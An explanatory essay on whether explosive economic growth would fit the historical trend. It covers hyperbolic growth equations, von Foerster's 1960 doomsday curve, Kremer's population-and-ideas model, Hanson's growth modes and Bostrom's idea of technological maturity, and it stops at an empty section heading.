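# Technological maturity and explosive growth: would a rapid explosion fit the historical trend?

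## The claim, and how accelerating growth works

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown by a few percent in most years since the middle of the twentieth century, but for most of the last twelve thousand years it grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. In the usual reconstructions, growth sped up as the economy became larger. Some people who study this history expect growth to continue at its modern rate, or to slow as populations stop rising. Others think the long acceleration is a reason to take seriously a further jump, with the world economy doubling in years or months instead of decades.

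Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated the second view in *This Can't Go On* (2021). He argued that the present is unusual and unstable, and that nobody should be surprised by an explosion in economic and scientific progress that leads to technological maturity. Such an explosion, he wrote, "would arguably be right on trend". By an explosion he meant growth that speeds up until the world economy doubles every year, week or even hour. Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having capabilities close to the maximum feasible in economic productivity and control over nature. Karnofsky thought growth might instead fade into stagnation, or a catastrophe might end it.

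The passage contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that present growth cannot last. This rests on arithmetic and physical limits, since an economy that keeps doubling eventually outgrows any fixed stock of atoms or energy. The second is that an explosion could end in technological maturity, which depends on where the limits of technology lie and whether very fast growth would approach them before it stalled. The third is that an explosion would fit the historical trend, which is a statistical claim about the shape of past growth.

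One part of Karnofsky's three-part claim can be true without the others, so a good argument for one part does little to support the other two. Growth at today's rate could be unsustainable and fade out over a few centuries without an explosion. A new technology could also set off an explosion that nothing in the historical record had foreshadowed. The word "trend" also needs a mathematical definition before anyone can test whether an explosion would fit it.

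### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it increases in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation of the doubling time, such as 35 years at 2% or 10 years at 7%. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts GWP in 2019 at about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. Doubling in 19 years is growth of roughly 3.7% a year.

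Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant. With y for GWP, t for time and s for a constant, the equation is

dy/dt = s·y

The left-hand side is the amount the economy adds per year. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s, whatever the economy's size. A savings account at fixed interest grows this way. Its doubling time is constant, and although the balance eventually passes any given figure, it is finite on every date.

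A small change gives a very different curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, works from an equation that goes back to a 1960 paper on world population:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Now the growth rate is s·y^B, so it depends on the size of the economy. The exponent B is the scale effect. If B is zero, the growth rate is the constant s, and the equation is the exponential one again. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms. With B = 1, an economy of twice the size grows at twice the rate, and with B = 0.55 it grows at about 1.46 times the rate. Growth whose percentage rate rises is called superexponential. When the rate rises as a power of the level, as in this equation, the growth is called hyperbolic, because with B = 1 the graph of y against time is a hyperbola.

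The solution, for B above zero, is

y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

Here T is a date that depends on s, B and the starting level of y. The bracket is the time left until T, multiplied by a constant. As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Because the exponent is negative, this makes y grow without limit, and the formula gives infinity at T.

A change of variable shows how a quantity can reach infinity on a particular date. Let x = y^(−B), a number that gets smaller as the economy gets larger. Substituting this into the growth equation gives dx/dt = −s·B, which means that x falls by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, and when x is zero, y is infinite.

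The solution also yields a simple expression for the growth rate, 1/(B·(T − t)). Halve the time left and the growth rate doubles.

Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity. Some superexponential curves don't have one; they grow ever faster but stay finite on every date. Roodman repeats a joke about this difference by Robert Solow, the economist behind the standard model of steady growth. Solow distinguished a quantity that eventually exceeds any bound from one that exceeds "any stated bound before Christmas".

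### A worked example

For the scale effect, take B = 0.55, the value Roodman estimated from a statistical model of twelve thousand years of GWP. For y to double, the time left until T has to shrink to 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, of its previous length. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before. If the doubling between 2000 and 2019 lay exactly on such a curve, the next one would take about 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6. The table compares this with an exponential economy that keeps doubling every 19 years.

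| GWP relative to 2019 | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic (B = 0.55) | Length of the latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2038 | 2032 | 13 years |
| 4 times | 2057 | 2041 | 9 years |
| 8 times | 2076 | 2047 | 6 years |
| 16 times | 2095 | 2051 | 4 years |
| 1,024 times | 2209 | 2059 | 5 months |

The doubling times of 13, 9, 6, 4 and so on years are each the same fraction of the one before, so their sum is finite even if the series never ends. The sum here is about 41 years, which means infinitely many doublings fit in before roughly 2060, with all those after the first ten taking less than a year in total. The exponential economy in 2060 would be about four and a half times its 2019 size.

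This calculation illustrates how the formula behaves; it is not a forecast. The date is based on one recent doubling and one estimate of B, and it is sensitive to both. Roodman's standard error on B is 0.05. If B is 0.45, two standard errors below the estimate, the remaining doublings take about 52 years; if it is 0.65, two above, they take about 33. At B = 0.1 they would take about 265 years, and as B approaches zero, the time to the singularity grows without limit. The result therefore depends heavily on whether B is really above zero and whether it has stayed the same.

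Output cannot be infinite either. Roodman reads the singularity as a sign that the equation is no longer accurate, because it leaves out something that can safely be ignored only at ordinary growth rates. This could be time lags. In the equation, every advance spreads through the whole economy instantly, which causes little error when growth is 1% a year but might cause a lot at 1% an hour. It could also be energy, since the equation doesn't account for the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Neither omission rules out a very large increase before the equation fails, and Roodman says GWP could still become "stupendously big".

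### Why ideas can make growth accelerate

An equation can fit the data without explaining why a larger world grows faster. Growth economists usually attribute the faster growth to a property of ideas.

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's. A surgeon operating on one patient cannot operate on another at the same time, and fuel that one driver burns is gone. Ideas are nonrival. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, uses one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. A few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, will save a child who is dying of dehydration from diarrhoea. Once somebody had discovered the recipe, it could save any number of children, and no family that used it left less of it for others. Thomas Jefferson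 made the same point by comparing an idea to a candle flame, which can light another candle without getting dimmer.

A firm can double its output of computers by building a second, identical factory with the same number of workers and machines. It does not have to reinvent the computer, because both factories can use the same design. Doubling the rival inputs, here workers and machines, is therefore enough to double output. If knowledge improves as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Jones also explains how sharing ideas affects income per person. A new computer makes one worker more productive, while a new idea, such as the code for the first spreadsheet, can make any number of workers more productive. A larger population can therefore get more benefit from each idea, and it has more people who might come up with the next one.

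Roodman uses a numerical example to show how increasing returns produce accelerating growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every stock, raising each to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is four times as large and raises every stock from 2 to 6, so output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output thus grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and would grow 49-fold in the third. The acceleration comes entirely from technology growing along with the other inputs. If technology stayed at 1, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth at a constant rate.

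Labour also grows with output in this example. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky describes this as a people–ideas feedback loop: more people produce more ideas, which raise output, which supports more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a formal model on the same logic. If technology limits how many people the world can feed, and more people means more technology, then for most of history the population's growth rate should have been proportional to its size, as in the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

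Nonrivalry makes acceleration possible but does not guarantee it. Romer (1989) concluded in *Endogenous Technological Change* that a large population is not enough to generate growth. In his model, the stock of human capital determines the growth rate. Ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Karnofsky himself notes that, in that case, a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

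### On trend since when?

Karnofsky illustrates his claim with two charts of the same data. The first begins in 1950 and is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth rate was roughly constant. The second begins in 5000 BC and gets steeper and steeper. Explosive growth would fit the trend in the second chart but not the first.

In Roodman's series, GWP grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820, with an average doubling time of about 1,300 years. Between 1820 and 2000 the average doubling time was about 32 years, and the latest doubling took 19 years. The earliest figure is a rough reconstruction (four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year), but no plausible correction to it would bring the 1,300-year average close to 32 years.

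The short view covers the last two centuries, and its best evidence is income per person in the richest countries. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman acknowledges that this growth has been remarkably steady. GWP is weaker evidence for steady growth over the whole period, because its doubling time kept shortening after 1820. Since 1960, though, GWP has grown more slowly than his model predicts, and world population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. Someone who extrapolates from these facts would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, and would consider an explosion a wild departure from trend.

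Roodman's case for giving the long run of history more weight than the last two centuries is partly theoretical. Increasing returns easily explain acceleration, whereas the standard models produce constant growth only because their builders assume that some input, such as technology, grows at a constant rate. He finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from the older pattern, though he allows that it could equally be a transition to slower growth.

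The difficulty with the long view is that the feedback loop broke during the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries became richer. Extra output stopped leading to more people and made the existing people richer instead. Karnofsky dates the change from accelerating to constant growth to that shift, though he notes that whether past growth followed the accelerating curve is still debated. Even if it did, "on trend" can only mean a return to the pattern before the transition, which would require something to replace population growth in the loop. He suggests technologies that could copy human minds, or advanced AI that served the same purpose.

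## 1960 to 2000: the first models of accelerating growth

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, were the first to fit the hyperbolic equation to human history. *Doomsday* applied it to world population and found that the formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. More than thirty years later, Kremer gave the equation an economic explanation. The economist Robin Hanson then instead described the same history as a few long stretches of steady growth separated by jumps. Roodman names Kremer and Hanson as influences on his work.

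### The doomsday equation

The 1960 argument began with the standard model of animal populations. In this model, a population of size *N* grows at a rate *a*, equal to births minus deaths per head. With unlimited food and no enemies, *a* stays constant and growth is exponential. Ecologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. The population then levels off along an S-shaped curve. Such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes reasonably well.

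Von Foerster and colleagues thought crowding might do the opposite for a species that communicates. Animals that cannot communicate are stuck in something close to a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains another loses. People can form coalitions, and if the coalitions grow wide enough, the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. Extra members make the coalition more versatile and better at coping with hazards, so the growth rate could rise with numbers instead of falling. They wrote this as

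a = a₀·N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. It is the hyperbolic equation again, with 1/k as the scale effect B. Its solution is

N = K/(T − t)^k

Here K bundles the other constants together and T is the finite-time singularity, which the paper calls "doomsday".

The coalition argument gives a reason for growth to speed up as population rises, but it doesn't explain why the growth rate should follow a power law or how large the power should be. Both had to come from the data. The three engineers found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, spread over about a hundred generations from the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded figures that seemed to repeat one another and fitted the curve by least squares, which gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and T = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

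A k of 0.990 means a scale effect of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. Each doubling therefore uses up about half of the time left before T. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, illustrates the pattern with invented round numbers: 100 million people in the year 1, 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875.

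The fraction .87 of a year falls on 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026. With a margin of five and a half years either way, the day of the week was mostly a joke, as Alexander says, but the paper had a serious purpose. In the population debate of the 1950s, pessimists expected famine and optimists expected technology to keep everyone fed. Because the curve had run smoothly through several technological revolutions, Von Foerster and colleagues concluded that the optimists were right about food. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold births to a little over two children per family.

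They also claimed that the predicted date was stable. Someone using the formula in Charlemagne's time could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, in Elizabeth I's to within 110, and in Napoleon's to within 30. That would be impressive, but no one in Charlemagne's time had a count of the world's population to put into the formula. The formula also implies that the first human lived 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. It therefore fails at both ends, and any merit it has is in how it describes the two thousand years between.

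### What happened to the forecast

The table compares the formula's values, calculated from the published constants, with the actual population. The population figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's data, and the last two are rounded from standard United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
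| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades after the paper appeared, the world had more people than the formula predicted, by about 8% in 1960, 12% in 1980 and 6% in 1990. In *Estimating World GDP* (1998), the economist Brad DeLong put the population at 6 billion, while the formula predicted 6.4 billion. The population therefore fell below the prediction sometime in the 1990s.

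The growth rate had fallen below the formula's before then. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, against about 1.6% on the curve. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8%, against about 2.4%. Faster growth in the earlier decades offset this shortfall for a while, so anyone who compared only population totals in 1990 would have judged the forecast a success, about ten years after the relationship behind it had stopped holding.

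By 2020 the formula's prediction was more than three times the actual population. Its margin of error is too small to explain the gap, since moving the singularity to 2032 and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives almost 15 billion people for 2020. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted doomsday, the world had a little over eight billion people, while the formula predicted more than a trillion.

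Hanson wrote that such models became infamous as warnings against taking one's model too literally. The failure is good evidence that the relationship between population and growth stopped holding in the late twentieth century. It is weaker evidence about whether the relationship held before then, and testing that requires an explanation of why it would have held.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation combines an old idea about population with a newer one about technology. Neither produces accelerating growth on its own.

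The old idea comes from Thomas Malthus. Suppose that people work a fixed amount of land, and that output is

A·N^α

where A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the harvest. Income per person is output divided by N, or A·N^(α−1), and it falls as the land fills up.

Malthus assumed that people multiply when income is above some level and die off when it is below. Call that level m. It need not be bare physical subsistence, and it can differ between societies. Population then settles where income per person equals m, which gives

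N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

In the theory, a better plough makes everyone richer for a time, but families then grow until income falls back to m. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the lasting result as a larger but not significantly richer population.

The exponent shows how strongly population responds. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then α is two thirds and the exponent is 3. A 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In terms of growth rates,

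growth rate of N = (growth rate of A)/(1−α)

The newer idea concerns where technology comes from. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and because ideas are nonrival, everybody can use all of them. With g for research productivity per person,

growth rate of A = g·N

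Substituting this into the line before gives

growth rate of N = g·N/(1−α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, and the feedback loop between people and ideas now gives it a mechanism. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the population would grow exponentially. If better technology did not lead to more people, the number of inventors would stay constant.

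Kremer's model applies to the whole area over which ideas can spread, however slowly. This is his reply to the objection that China and India had enormous populations but did not lead the world in modern technology. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but is far richer, because it can use inventions from everywhere and has the skills and institutions to do so. Poverty may also make people worse inventors, which could cancel the advantage of a larger population when countries are compared at a given date. This makes no difference in the model's long run, because income per person stays near m and each inventor's productivity therefore stays about the same.

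Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the simple model, a given number of inventors raises technology by a fixed percentage each year. Kremer also considers a much less favourable rule, in which they raise it by a fixed amount, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances. The population growth rate is then proportional to N^α, or roughly N^(2/3), rather than N. Growth is still hyperbolic, so diminishing returns to research slow the acceleration but don't stop it, provided that better technology keeps increasing the population.

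Each invention might instead have made the next one easier, regardless of population size. Kremer calculates that for this effect to match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology had about doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate should have increased eightfold, but no such increase had occurred.

In his full model, population does not reach infinity, because it can grow only at a limited speed instead of adjusting at once. As invention accelerates, population growth cannot keep up, so income per person rises. At high incomes people have fewer children, and population growth slows. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, studies a later model with a similar aim, which matches thousands of years of almost unchanged living standards followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries.

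### The test against a million years of population

Kremer used estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 to calculate the average growth rate in each of the 37 intervals between them. He then regressed the growth rate on the population at the start of each interval. If his model was right, the slope would be positive and the line would pass through the origin, whereas the slope would be zero if population had no influence on technology.

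The slope was 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and the intercept was indistinguishable from zero. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point faster. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

The 92% figure somewhat overstates the model's fit, because the last few centuries supply most of the variation. When Kremer gave the longer intervals more weight, the slope barely changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. Dropping everything before 200 BC left the slope at about 0.54. Using evenly spaced intervals of about two centuries raised it to 1.11. Kremer expected this increase because growth speeds up within a long interval, so the average growth rate is higher than the rate at the start. Three other historians' population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. The slope was therefore positive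 in all of these tests, but its size varied with the data and method.

Random errors in the ancient figures should make the relationship harder to detect. If a historian puts the population of some year too low, growth up to the next estimate looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Systematic errors would be more worrying, for instance if historians had filled gaps with a smoothly accelerating curve. But Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas was Kremer's main source, seem to have assumed that population rises after a great invention and then levels off, which would bias the data against his result.

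He also estimated the exponent on N from the data. The estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980, and he advised treating them with caution. An exponent near 1 agrees with the 1960 result, but the two tests are not independent because they use overlapping historical estimates.

Individual centuries often don't fit the rule. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million in the century of the Mongol conquests. A regression that stops soon after those disasters and does not correct for the uneven intervals finds no significant effect. Kremer also tested whether the relationship changed in 1800, around the time of the Industrial Revolution. He could not reject a single stable relationship using the full data, but he found a break when he cut the data off in 1960, before population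 growth began to slow.

### Regions isolated by the sea

A regression on world history alone cannot rule out that something else grew alongside population and caused the acceleration. Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. From then until about 1500, hardly any ideas passed between them. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

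By 1500 the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts, with the Old World first. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australia's people were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania, by Kremer's account, lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Archaeological finds indicate that Tasmanians once made bone tools but later lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers only about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

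Population density gives a rough numerical check. The last column of the table shows the densities the model produces when Kremer sets its growth constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
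| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of getting the technological order right by luck is 1 in 24, or about 4%. Adding Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120. The comparison also ends before the Industrial Revolution, so whatever caused that event cannot explain why the Americas were ahead of Australia in 1500.

However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of population from the effect of land. Kremer uses area as a stand-in for population because nobody counted the inhabitants of these regions in 10,000 BC. A bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate, a wider range of climates, and more neighbouring societies to copy, and any of these would produce the same ranking. The odds of 1 in 24 also hold only if the ranking was predicted in advance, but economists already knew which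 continents had been ahead in 1500.

We also can't infer the form of the relationship from the ranking, because any rule by which size helps would give the same one, including a rule with a scale effect well below 1. The model does less well on the densities, which are a harder test. It underestimates the density of the Americas by a factor of more than six, and it needs a growth constant about six times as large as the one in the regression. Kremer shows that a larger starting population, together with treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, would raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2, much closer to the estimate. He regarded the rest of the mismatch as partly a sign that the simple rule for producing ideas was wrong.

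The isolated regions are decent evidence that the pace of technological progress depends on scale, but weak evidence that it is exactly proportional to scale, which is the assumption that makes a formula go to infinity. Roodman, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, calls Kremer's paper the only earlier one he found that did proper econometrics on this question.

### Hanson's growth modes

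In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000), Hanson studied output instead of population. He started from a series by DeLong, who had used a simple relation between population growth and income to convert population estimates into GWP estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

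His basic idea needs only ordinary exponential growth. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector inside it starts at size 1 and doubles every 15. After 75 years the new sector has grown to 32 but is still only about 3% of the total, so overall growth has barely changed. After about 150 years it is as large as the old economy, and from then on the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's rate. Someone who saw only the total would see a long period of slow growth and then a sudden acceleration, even though neither sector's growth rate had changed.

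Most fast-growing sectors slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Hanson supposes that only very rarely does a new way of growing reshape the whole economy and continue at its own speed. He calls each such way of growing a growth mode.

He fitted two versions. In the first, GWP is the sum of four exponentials. The second, which he preferred, needs only three but adds a parameter for each transition that controls how abruptly one mode gives way to the next. The speed-ups in the table are the ratios of successive doubling times.

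| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Speed-up | Doubling time, preferred version | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 860 years | about 270 times | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 15 times | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 4 times | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson found the mode with a 58-year doubling time hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum cannot produce a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. The preferred version removes it by combining two modes of size x and y as

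(x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

When c is 1, this is ordinary addition. When c is large, the bigger mode takes over almost at once, and when c is close to zero, the two growth rates blend for a long time. The fitted c was 2.4 for the start of farming, a sharp change that Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, a very slow change. He attributes this to farming and industry helping each other, as better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better equipment.

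Under this version, the Industrial Revolution was still in progress in 2000. The economy doubled about every 15 years because it combined an old mode with a new one that doubled every 6.3 years. The new mode would become the larger part in 2020. Hanson noticed that science had grown at roughly the right speed for the new mode. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when GWP took about a century to double, and the number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years. He took this as weak evidence that networks of specialists sharing knowledge were what was really new about the industrial mode.

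The formula gives a doubling time of about twelve and a half years in 2020, when the two modes are equal in size and the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs. But the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, and no shift toward the faster mode had appeared.

Both versions follow the historical data closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. The best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers, compared with at most three for a hyperbola, and a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit the data more closely. Roodman, in the same comment, objects that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, has no systematic way of weighing closeness of fit against simplicity.

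### Dating the next jump

To forecast a fourth growth mode, Hanson treated two numbers as random draws at each transition: how many times the economy doubles under one mode before the next takes over, and how much faster the economy grows under the next. If each number's distribution stays the same, its past values are a sample of what to expect.

He estimated the next mode's doubling time by dividing the present one by past speed-ups. In the preferred version, 6.3 years divided by about 250 or 140 gives 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Treating the evolution of brains as an even earlier mode gave him another estimate, 2.1 weeks. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, and the foraging economy grew about 150 times faster than that. The simple sum, which starts from a present doubling time of 15 years, gives a much wider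 range: the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years.

The method's dates for the next growth mode are even less settled, ranging from 1963 to 2162. In the preferred version, the economy doubled 8.9 times under foraging and 7.6 times under farming. Industry had contributed more than 9.2 doublings by 2000, so if it lasted for as many doublings as either earlier mode, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Sixteen doublings, the number for brain size, would put the date at 2072. When Hanson counted only the doublings that occur while a mode is dominant, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. The simple-sum version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

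Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that GWP would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, chiefly because it put the main transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method was less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The close match between the two doubling-time estimates offers limited reassurance, because the world economy has not yet grown that fast.

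Such a jump would give very little warning. In Hanson's example, it first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its usual value (for example, from 4% a year to about 4.2%). The year before, the increase is less than 0.4% of the usual value. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

His popular account of the theory, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives inconsistent numbers. It describes an economy that doubles every 15 years and then speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250, after which it would double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The printed range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper.

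### How much can two transitions show?

The pattern rests on two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The evolution of brains adds a third only if growth in brain size counts as the same kind of process as economic growth, and Hanson himself says the two are not directly comparable. The speed-ups in the two transitions, by factors of 250 and 140, look similar only if the Industrial Revolution is treated as a single step. The simple sum model splits it into two steps, with factors of 15 and 4, neither of which is close to 250.

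The foraging mode rests on even less data. Hanson had two population figures for the period before 10,000 BC, ten thousand people at two million BC and half a million at about 750,000 BC. Growing from ten thousand people to the four million of 10,000 BC takes between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 230,000 years. Hanson mostly assumed that growth was constant over those two million years, because the genetic evidence did not rule it out.

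Hanson has usually stated the conclusion tentatively. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In 2008 he wrote that we would be fools to confidently expect all patterns to continue, but that ignoring them also seemed foolish. The published article opened with the statement that he expected a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In a blog post he called this a bit too bold and gave his last draft, in which he had said only that such a change might come.

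His estimates also changed a good deal as he developed the idea. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list on 5 June 1998, he suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published in a journal the same month, puts the change roughly a century and a half away, based on historical trends. Two years later he estimated a transition within a century to a doubling time of about two weeks. The estimates changed because he used different data for the distant past and described the same few events in different ways.

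Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* accepts much of this criticism. He sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess about what would happen if they did. That seems about right, since two earlier jumps show that a jump is possible but are little evidence of when to expect another.

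### One curve or a few jumps

Roodman frames the choice between these models as whether growth is exponential with occasional step changes in its rate, or superexponential. Over the longest span, the two descriptions are more similar than they seem. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy doubled 8.9 times under foraging, and then the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. The economy doubled another 7.6 times under farming, and then the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. Both times, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to the size of the economy, which is the relationship von Foerster and Kremer had found for population. Hanson's history therefore resembles their curve, except that the growth rate rises in two steps instead of continuously.

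He also suggests that the jumps may share a cause, the size of the economy. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or a larger economy may have more chances to stumble on one.

The models disagree about whether growth accelerated within each era, and Kremer's table has evidence for both sides. In the forager era growth accelerates, with the population's doubling time falling from about 230,000 years to about 160,000, and then to some 22,000 after 25,000 BC. Hanson discarded these old estimates as speculation. The farming era looks more like Hanson's steady mode. Population grew by about 0.08% a year from 4000 BC to the year 1, and by about 0.07% a year from then to 1600, even though there were far more people to have ideas. Kremer reports an acceleration over this period because his first interval starts in 10,000 BC and so includes the slow millennia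 when farming was only beginning to spread. How reliable such figures are is also disputed.

Kremer objected to models with sharp breaks for other reasons. They seldom predict when a break will occur, and they treat most of history as stagnant, even though it produced the wheel, the plough and Euclid's geometry. He added that many economic historians had come to see the Industrial Revolution as more continuous than its name implies.

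Decades of steady growth count against a smoothly accelerating curve. If history is instead a series of separate growth modes, steady growth is expected between jumps, so the last seventy years are not evidence against another jump. This also makes the second view harder to refute, because a jump that hasn't happened yet could still come later.

A continuing curve needs a feedback loop that still works, while a new mode needs a specific innovation that the current economy lacks and that counting doublings cannot identify. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the long-run data are mainly valuable as support for a model in which population and technology drive each other, and that they contain very little information about the time between transitions. A continuing curve would also give more warning, because growth would climb over several decades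 before it became extreme. With a jump like Hanson's, the statistics would look normal until a few years before the economy was doubling every month.

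## From 2003: technological maturity as an endpoint

The growth models of 1960 to 2000 have no realistic endpoint. Von Foerster's curve runs to infinity, and Hanson's growth modes have no upper limit. If technology has limits, neither pattern can continue forever. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, tried to work out what lies at those limits in writings that began in 2003. He was more interested in computer simulations and human extinction than in growth rates, and his concept of technological maturity does not specify how long reaching it would take.

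### The simulation argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* argued that at least one of three statements is true: (1) almost all civilizations at our stage die out before becoming "posthuman", (2) posthuman civilizations almost never run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, or (3) we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If many civilizations survived and ran such simulations, simulated people would vastly outnumber the original ones, and we would have little reason to think we were among the originals.

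The argument depends on computing power becoming extremely abundant. Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only nanotechnological designs that already existed on paper, might perform 10⁴² operations a second and could run the simulation in about a millionth of a second.

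Bostrom counted a civilization as posthuman once it had most of the capabilities that people can already show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. This standard depends on present knowledge, so a civilization could meet it using only technologies that people have already imagined. Bostrom (2016) restated the three options in terms of "technological maturity" in *Are you in a computer simulation?*

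### Four families of futures

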